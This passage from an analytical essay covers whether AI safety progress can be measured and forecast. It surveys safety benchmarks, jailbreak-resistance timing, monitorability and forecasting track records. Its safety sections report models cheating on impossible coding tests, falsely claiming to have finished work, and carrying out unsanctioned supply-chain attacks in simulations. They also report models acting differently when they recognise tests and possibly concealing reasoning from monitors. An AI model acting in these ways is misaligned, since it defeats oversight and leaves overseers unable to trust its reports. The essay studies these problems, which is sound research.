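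Later work has mostly supported the warning and added to it. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight with unusable results. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Benchmarks meant to measure the same kind of safety often ranked models quite differently, and some of their correlations were zero or negative. Sharing an answer format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another AI model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as covering the same subject.

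These weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues compare the benchmarks with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score adds up five signs that need not correlate, and it is still useful. Safety may also consist of several things that don't correlate. In that case, a forecast of "AI safety" in general has no clear meaning, and people should forecast each part separately.

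### How a scoring rule can decide the result

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show how much can depend on the way researchers turn behaviour into a score. In a benchmark called R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline result is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

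F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels everything unsafe catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the program only 0.5, the same as guessing.

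AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. In the version Wang and colleagues used, a model that refuses gets the same score as one that tries to cause harm and fails completely, so safety scores could fall as models become more competent, even if they refuse just as often. For InjecAgent, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, the researchers excluded unreadable answers, leaving as few as 38.7% of a model's answers. If 40% of a model's answers are valid and it resists the attack in 90% of those, its rate across all its answers could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on what happened in the rest.

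Eighteen models completed all three benchmarks, and a different model did best on each. Llama-3.1-8B did best on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. The benchmarks test different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't think the disagreement makes any of them invalid. But a developer choosing the best-performing model would pick a different one depending on the benchmark.

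Small samples were also misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so anyone looking for trends in safety will often have about seven data points.

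### Hours to break a safeguard, and rates of bad behaviour

The best candidate for a unit of safety progress is the effort needed to defeat a model's safeguards. AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that finding such a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. According to Computer Weekly, the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

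AISI has broken every system it has tested, so recording only whether it succeeded would have shown no improvement. It also recorded how many hours each system took to break, and these showed a large improvement. In Ren and colleagues' study, resistance to jailbreaks had a low correlation with capability, so it doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get bigger.

A 40-fold increase in six months means doubling about every five weeks, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The Decoder reports that AISI later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That is no obvious improvement on "several hours", although cyber and biological safeguards may not be comparable. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The time needed to develop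 a jailbreak also depends on who is attacking and with what tools, so it could fall without any change in the model if attackers get better AI assistants.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research group FAR.AI measured the safeguards of four leading models by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who only wants an answer will use whichever capable model is cheapest to break, so a forecast for the best-protected model could come true while the danger to the public hardly changed. Forecasters therefore need to specify whether they mean the best-protected model, the average or the least protected.

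Companies also publish rates of undesired behaviour in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2026. When a coding task was impossible, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. We can't use these figures to judge which model is more honest, because they count different things. They also don't show how often either model cheats in ordinary use, where most tasks are possible. They would be much more useful if companies ran the same test on each new model.

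In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Safeguards against misuse by people may improve from one model to the next while the models' own conduct gets worse, and a single overall safety figure would hide that.

### Models that recognise tests

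All of these measures assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that some models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Großmann describes an experiment in which researchers gave models extra training on texts about how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Großmann thinks this suggests that awareness of tests can inflate safety scores, though the models may have become more cautious everywhere.

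Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it thinks they are real and in 1% when it thinks they are tests. If it recognises 30% of tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 7.3%. If its successor recognises 80% of tests but otherwise behaves the same, they will measure 2.8%. The measured rate would fall by more than 60% although users would be no safer, and a forecaster who had predicted 2.8% would still get an excellent score.

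Researchers can partly correct for this if they know when a model has recognised a test. They can check by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, but this method may become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked properties that help people catch an AI agent doing something undesirable, and found that many were weakening. Großmann cites research showing that developers can make the problem worse by training models against monitors that read their reasoning, because the models may learn to conceal what they are doing.

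Monitors are hard to evaluate. In November 2026 AISI published a case study on how the choice of attacks in a test can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. If the attacks are too easy to spot, even a poor monitor will catch most of them.

### Ten checks with the same blind spot

Since no single test is good enough, companies combine many. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, think combining results can lead to a badly wrong conclusion even when every individual result is correct. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. At each stage, people and agents would produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

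The researchers imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is safe. If the papers are independent, the combined evidence is very strong. But they might all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Bowkis and colleagues. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of ten checks has a 20% chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that the flaw is of a kind none of the checks can detect, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%, about half a million times higher. Each check can still have a 20% miss rate overall, so someone who examined them one at a time would notice no difference.

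Ninety more checks of the same kind would leave the chance at 5%, but one check that works differently would cut it to 1% if it had a 20% chance of missing the flaw when the others cannot detect it. A company would therefore learn more from one new kind of evidence than from many similar results.

The effect on the final safety estimate is just as large. Suppose the company initially puts the chance of a serious flaw in the model at 10%, and the checks never raise a false alarm. After ten passes, it would put the chance at about one in 90 million if it treated the checks as independent. With the shared blind spot, the right answer is about one in 180. That answer depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, which is itself a guess.

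Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in research done by AI. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They may also make mistakes that people wouldn't look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the tested model what the test is about. Because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

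In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, the substance that supposedly carried light waves, before giving it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because an overconfident assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Their argument assumes that the first serious mistake would be catastrophic. So far, models' misbehaviour has often been easy to catch, and researchers have learned from it. The argument is much stronger for future systems that can do serious damage and whose work people can't follow. It also describes only what could happen, and nobody has yet measured how often errors of this kind survive review.

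### Goodhart's law, and the case for using bad measures

A valid measure may stop being valid once people are rewarded for improving it, which Ren and colleagues call Goodhart's law. Experiments have shown this effect in AI. Developers often train a model to score well with a second model that stands in for human judgement. Großmann cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which the quality of the answers, judged by a better standard, first rose as the training got stronger and then fell, because the model had learned to exploit the second model's mistakes.

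A forecast can turn a measure into a target, because forecasts attract attention and the people who want them usually want to act on them. If a regulator promised lighter rules once the rate of successful attacks fell below 4%, companies would have good reason to block the particular attacks in the test. A company has little reason to train for the measure if researchers keep the questions private and nobody's funding depends on the result.

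The main reply is that people find out what is wrong with a measure only by using it. Early tests of safeguards mostly counted how often a model refused harmful requests, so a model that refused everything could get a perfect score. Researchers then built over-refusal benchmarks, which count how often a model refuses harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that these measure something separate. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on over-refusal, and OR-Bench, one of the new benchmarks, was clearly closer to other over-refusal tests than to any of the capability tests they tried. Wang and colleagues' false trade-off also disappeared because they kept adding models.

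BBQ, a bias benchmark, is a less encouraging example. Some of its questions state the answer plainly, and its creators included them only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues complained in 2024 that developers such as Google DeepMind reported results on the plain questions as evidence of safety. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that companies still often reported BBQ accuracy and no other measure of bias. Using a measure exposes its faults, but somebody has to want a better one before the faults get fixed. Companies may have taken over-refusal seriously because it annoys paying customers. A test that fails to detect scheming would create no such pressure until it was too late.

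AISI's work on monitoring is probably the best recent case for measuring early. In May 2026 AISI described how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to erode unless someone intervened. It then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. Its measures were imperfect, but by December they were good enough for Taylor and colleagues to report that some of these properties were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

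### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be whether measurements made before a model's release predict what it does afterwards. Researchers could record several safety scores for each new model, wait a year, and count how often monitors caught it acting outside its instructions. A safety score would be worth forecasting if it predicted those failures better than a capability score did.

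Wang and colleagues tried something similar with substitutes for real-world behaviour. After they adjusted for the models' general knowledge, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks. That is encouraging, but both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and with only 19 models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. When they compared the safety scores with success at ordinary tasks, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 models. To reach that number, companies would have to share data on many models, including minor updates, and these models would not be fully independent of one another.

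A second test would deal with correlated errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide mistakes in a collection of research papers while another team, also with AI help, tries to find them. The share of mistakes found would measure how well people can show that a system is safe, which is half of what safety progress means. Researchers could repeat the exercise every year and forecast the result. The test would miss any kind of mistake neither team thought of.

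If safety scores did well in both tests, it would be hard to argue that safety progress can't be measured in the systems people use now. If they did no better than capability scores, indicator forecasts would predict little more than the scores themselves. Neither outcome would be much evidence about systems that outperform the people checking them. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans, and a measure that has worked on all of those could fail on the first model that is stronger.

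## How accurate past forecasts have been

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind in which forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and Something Something v2 (video recognition) measure capability. Adversarial CIFAR-10 is closer to safety, because it measures how often an image classifier correctly classifies pictures that someone has altered to fool it.

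Between 60 and 70 people took part, competing for $5,000 per benchmark. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their 90% credible intervals as well as their central estimates. These were the results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
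| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If forecasters are well calibrated, two or more of four independent results will fall outside their 90% intervals about 5% of the time. These results weren't independent, since both misses came from language models improving faster than people expected, so they were closer to one large surprise than two.

The size of the MATH error also depended on the date. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that a single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Its developers published the result on the day the forecasts resolved. If the forecast had resolved a day earlier, it would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. One paper can sharply raise a benchmark record, so a forecaster's score on any one date is partly luck.

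Small prizes, averaging about $20 per person per question, may partly explain some of the forecasters' errors, as may Hypermind's interface, which limited how wide an interval they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on interval width, and Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

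By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH score was already above the 52% that the original contestants had forecast for June 2025. In 2025 a leading model scored 97.3% on a 500-question version of MATH.

Some of the forecasters who made new predictions for 2023 after seeing Minerva's result did better. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had another month, but the MMLU result was again far outside their predicted range. Steinhardt had also written down his reasons, so he could check his reasoning as well as his numbers. Most of the improvements he listed had happened, but he had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data. He cautions that his good record covers only two questions.

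Steinhardt's 2023 review covers only MATH and MMLU, so the contest has just one scored result on robustness, from 2022. Steinhardt called that result somewhat worrying at the time because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly and safety slowly. It is very weak evidence for that. The score was 3.8 points below the forecast and within the forecast's interval. The benchmark, CIFAR-10, consists of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and a classifier's resistance to altered pixels has little to do with whether a language model will deceive its users or help someone make a weapon. The contest also recorded the best published result, which depends on how many researchers are working on the benchmark. If they move to a newer one, the best result on CIFAR-10 will stop improving, however well safety research is going.

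### Expert surveys and the distance to the future

Surveys of AI researchers give a longer record, though again mostly on capabilities. Alexander graded two of them in *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals. They had expected the history essay in 2023, which is when Alexander's judges decided AI had managed it.

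Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and their forecasts were very inaccurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the new medians and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had already happened before the survey. An AI system had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 group expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey, although the medians had put them between four and ten years away. The order in which AI solved the tasks had almost no correlation with the order the researchers expected.

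Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than working out a date. If a task seems hard but possible, six years sounds about right whether the year is 2016 or 2022. Across the 32 milestones, the typical expected date moved three years later in the six years between surveys, about halfway between no change and the six-year shift that would result if respondents gave the same number of years each time. The 2016 group may therefore have been lucky that the numbers of years it usually gave matched what happened next.

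The wording of a question could also change the answer by decades. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but the median for when they would be able to do so in every occupation was 2138.

A date forecast for alignment may just reflect how hard the problem feels. Apart Research's median, from dates people gave in 2022, was 2037, which was fifteen years away. Someone could test this by asking similar people again and seeing whether they now say 2041 without being able to point to bad news about alignment research.

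Even people who forecast AI full-time move their dates a lot. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked when several forecasters expected a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do any coding task as well as a top company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. Three of them, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario AI 2027, moved their median dates later during that year. Two of the three then moved theirs earlier again in the first quarter of 2026. New evidence may have justified these changes, but anyone planning around those two forecasters' dates would have had to change plans twice in a year.

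### The 2022 tournament, three years on

The tournament that produced the extinction estimates also included questions that people could check sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. On AI, participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

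| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was only 55%. Steinhardt says this was because they had not foreseen Minerva. The actual score passed 55% in the summer of 2023.

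The superforecasters expected too little change in some areas, but both they and the experts expected far too much in green technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. AI forecasts have usually been too low, but forecasts of safety progress could still be too high, because a safety technique might spread as slowly as carbon capture has.

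Two very simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters across the 38 questions. The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median was more accurate than extending the trend. A government that wants to predict next year's value of a safety measure should probably start by extending the past trend, and pay forecasters only if they can do better.

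Other tournaments also suggest that AI is harder to forecast than most subjects. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The forecasts had an average log score (higher is better) of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about continuous quantities. Alexander cites a comparison of yes-or-no questions in which Metaculus beat a simple rule by 0.88 points on AI and 1.25 points on all subjects. He adds that the AI questions may just have been harder.

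The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel will eventually give a much larger record, but many of its questions are about 2030 or 2040. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports low median forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, and notes the institute's finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on earlier benchmarks. The panelists disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the hard problems by 2030. Those forecasts will be easy to score, but the AGI dates in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* will take far longer, since the medians are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century.

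One of the panel's questions shows how easily people can misread a forecast. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different claims, because if everyone were certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", it would have no chance of being the most popular of the three options. The institute corrected its report after criticism, as readers noted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

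### The 2025 survey

Forecasts of capabilities have improved. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI for the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their forecasts with the results:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
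| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

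The benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than the 2021 forecasts. Two medians were almost exactly right, and one was too high. But the respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the same survey of ordinary AI researchers might have produced lower forecasts and larger errors.

The survey's timing also helped them. While it was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already beat the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement, though they were forecasting a date a year away. The overall median of 40% was accurate in good part because of the people who answered afterwards.

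Respondents were less accurate about AI's effects in the real world. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern about threefold. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, also forecast revenue much too low, while her benchmark forecasts were only somewhat too high. Epoch AI thinks this is partly because forecasters had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. Safety forecasts have the same problem, because developers keep changing the tests and few data series go back more than a year or two.

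The survey also asked respondents to estimate the chance that each of four OpenAI risk ratings would rise during 2025. Each rating covered how much harm OpenAI's models could do in one area before safeguards. Respondents gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. The fourth area was persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework in April, so nobody could score that question.

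Epoch AI calls this a mixed record. The median forecasts gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% for two of the three ratings, but their Brier score is about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time would have scored. The biggest error was on weapons, where many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Three questions about one company are too few to conclude much from. OpenAI also decides its own ratings, so respondents had to forecast what the company would be willing to declare as well as what its models could do. A higher rating means that a model could do more harm, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards around the model have improved.

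People sometimes summarize a forecaster's record as a percentage of hits, which is even harder to interpret. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its one-year predictions since 2018, and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. A hit rate of 48% could be excellent for bold predictions and poor for safe ones, and readers can't tell which these were without stated probabilities.

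### Goals with dates attached

Several well-known dates in AI safety are goals, though people often quote them as forecasts. A developer that sets itself a deadline is saying what it will try to do, and may think it has only a 30% chance of succeeding.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within four years. It set up a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it a share of the company's computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In late 2026 the deadline was still months away, and AISI had stated that year that alignment remained unsolved. OpenAI will almost certainly miss the goal, which it stopped pursuing in its original form long before the deadline.

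Dario Amodei of Anthropic set a narrower target in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, to reliably detect most problems with models by 2027. It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met this target, because that would require a list of all the problems, including those no method has found. Anthropic could make the target checkable by having one team plant faults in a model and another look for them, and by saying in advance what share the second team must find.

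John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, posted *The Plan* in 2021. He proposed first to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, and then to build an AI that learns human values and pursues them. He thought this had a better than even chance of working before AGI causes a catastrophe, but that deadline moves with every new forecast of AGI. His estimate remains unresolved, and even if things go well, people could argue for years about whether his plan was the reason.

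None of the three belongs in a record of forecasting accuracy. Outsiders could turn such goals into forecasts by estimating the chance that each developer will meet its own. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere suggests questions of this kind, such as whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed. He admits that these may make worse forecasting questions because success is hard to define.

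### From short questions to long ones

Forecasters earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, but people also ask them about events as distant as 2040. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives several reasons to doubt that skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.

Forecasters improve by making predictions, seeing the results and adjusting, and they can't do this often with questions that take fifteen years to resolve. They may also pick up habits that work only over short periods. For example, expecting things to change more slowly than most people think works well for the next six months but may not for the next twenty years. Forecasters may not notice such a habit, since they acquire many intuitions without knowing where they came from. The superforecasters' low probabilities for AI progress fit this explanation,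 but their overoptimism about carbon capture doesn't.

A forecaster who always predicts no change can have an excellent record until the change comes. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. There is about a two-thirds chance that twenty years will pass without one, during which people who said 0% will have better scores than people who correctly said 2%.

Two groups of forecasters with good records on short-term questions disagree about how soon AI will transform the world. Sempere's group expects it sooner than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, so the forecast a funder gets could depend on which group it hires.

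His most general worry is that forecasters may not have thought of the right possibility. As evidence comes in, they can shift probability only among the hypotheses they have. He points out that most observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for many years, did not foresee the rise of large language models. A carefully reasoned estimate in 2015 of how alignment research would go might still have been about a different kind of system.

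There is little direct evidence on long-range forecasts. Philip Tetlock wrote in 2015 that experts' accuracy in his early research had declined towards chance about five years out. In a 2023 study of slow-moving political variables, experts forecasting 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere describes as not terrible. How good that score is depends on how often the events happened. If about 8% of them did, answering 8% to every question would also have scored about 0.07.

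The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to get around this problem. If the most accurate forecasters on short-run questions had agreed about the risks by 2100, people might have given their view more weight. But the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Skill may still carry over to long-run questions, but nobody can test that until those questions resolve. With only 38 short-run questions, luck also affects how individual forecasters rank, which could hide a real link. For now, these track records don't help anyone choose between a 0.38% and a 3% risk of extinction from AI.

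Safety progress is also harder to extrapolate than capabilities. Capability forecasters can rely on companies to keep spending money on better models because those models bring in revenue. Safety measures depend more on what a few companies and governments decide, and a forecast may change their decisions. If an institute predicts that attackers will break next year's safeguards in an hour, a developer may hire more people to strengthen them. If the safeguards then last longer, the forecast would be scored as inaccurate even though it helped improve them.

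### How many safety forecasts would be enough

The Hypermind contest, the 2022 tournament and the 2025 survey contain only one resolved forecast that clearly concerns a safety measure, the adversarial CIFAR-10 score for June 2022. A generous count would add OpenAI's three danger ratings and QuALITY, which researchers use in work on supervising strong AI but which mostly tracks capability. Five forecasts, all resolved while models were improving rapidly, are not enough to show whether people are good at forecasting safety progress.

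It is possible to estimate how many questions would be needed, and the following calculation is an illustration. Suppose forecasters compete with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, and that we count how often their forecast is closer to the result. Without any extra skill, they would win half the time. If their true rate of winning is p, the number of independent questions needed to have an 80% chance of detecting their skill, with a 5% risk of seeing skill where there is none, is roughly

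n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

One new model or one new kind of attack can change the results of many questions that resolve at the same time, so their outcomes are correlated. With ten questions per round and a correlation of 0.3 between outcomes within a round, measuring forecasters' accuracy to the same precision takes 3.7 times as many questions as it would if the outcomes were independent.

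| How often forecasters beat the trend | Independent questions | Rounds of ten related questions |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 | About 230 |
| 60% | About 150 | About 56 |
| 70% | About 37 | About 14 |

With a round of forecasts every three months, we could detect strong skill in three and a half years and moderate skill in fourteen. Asking more questions in each round would help only a little, because their outcomes would mostly depend on the same events. Spreading the questions across different developers and kinds of safeguard would help more, because their outcomes would be less correlated.

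The questions would have to be about tests that stay the same from one round to the next, have several past results, and are run by an independent group. Two suitable measures would be the hours an expert team needs to break a safeguard and the share of planted faults that auditors find in a model. Some of the measures should be ones that can get worse, so that forecasters can't do well by always predicting improvement. Forecasters should also have to beat a prediction based on capability scores alone, because many safety benchmarks rise with capability whatever safety researchers do.

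Three-month questions would not resolve Sempere's doubts about longer-range ones. The organizers could ask forecasters to predict the same measure three months, one year and three years ahead, and see how quickly their advantage over the trend shrinks. If the advantage had disappeared in the one-year forecasts, a regulator could use the three-month forecasts to schedule next quarter's tests but would have no reason to rely on the longer ones when planning for 2030.

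## Whether numbers mislead the people who use them

Critics call it false precision when an estimate is expressed more exactly, or with more apparent authority, than its evidence supports. A regulator may know that forecasters lose their advantage after three months and still rely on their figures for 2030, because a percentage for 2030 looks just like one for next quarter.

Numbers could mislead people in three ways. Readers may trust an estimate more because it is a number, anchor their own estimate on an earlier figure, or stop working on a risk after seeing a reassuringly low figure. Researchers have run large experiments on trust and anchoring, but most of what we know about complacency comes from the histories of particular technologies.

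### How officials respond to percentages

Intelligence agencies have long worried that percentages would make leaders too confident. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether the worry was justified. They gave 208 national security officials, mostly military officers, three invented proposals: a hostage rescue in Syria, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some officials, chosen at random, read the probabilities in words such as "likely", and the rest read percentages. All of the officials rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information on separate seven-point scales. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,458 members of the public, and gave one version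 of the hostage scenario to another 199 officials.

Overall, percentages didn't make people readier to act in any of the groups, as they should have if they create an illusion of rigour. With percentages, support for acting was 0.45 points lower among the public and 0.81 points lower, or about half a standard deviation, in the second group of officials. Those officials were also almost a full point keener to wait. In the main group of officials, support was only 0.10 points lower, which could easily have been chance.

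The percentages may have made people more careful only because they described a worse mission. In the hostage scenario, one version called it "unlikely" that the rescuers would hurt civilians, and the other put the chance at 35%. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The numerical version also gave a lower chance of success. It put the chance that the hostages were in the building at 65% and the chance of rescuing them if they were at 80%, or 52% overall, while the usual readings of "likely" and "very likely" in the verbal version give about 59%. The experiment is still evidence against the idea that percentages make officials reckless, but this difference in meaning could be hiding a small effect of that kind.

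Both versions also warned readers that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. People who see a p(doom) figure in a headline often get no such warning, so they may trust the figure more than the officials in the experiment trusted the percentages.

Barack Obama doesn't seem to have put too much trust in the numbers he received before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014) reports that the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts said 40%. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and by other accounts he treated it as a coin flip. He apparently took the disagreement as a sign of how little anyone knew.

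### Whether ranges help

Forecasters who fear that a single number will look too certain can give a range, but some worry that the public will then trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this worry in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

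Across the four experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, while the sentence lowered it by 0.55. The sentence also slightly reduced trust in the people who produced the number, but the range had no reliable effect on trust in them. The researchers then changed a live article on the BBC News website so that some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others saw the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who took part, those who saw the range thought the figure a little less certain but trusted it about as much as those who didn't.

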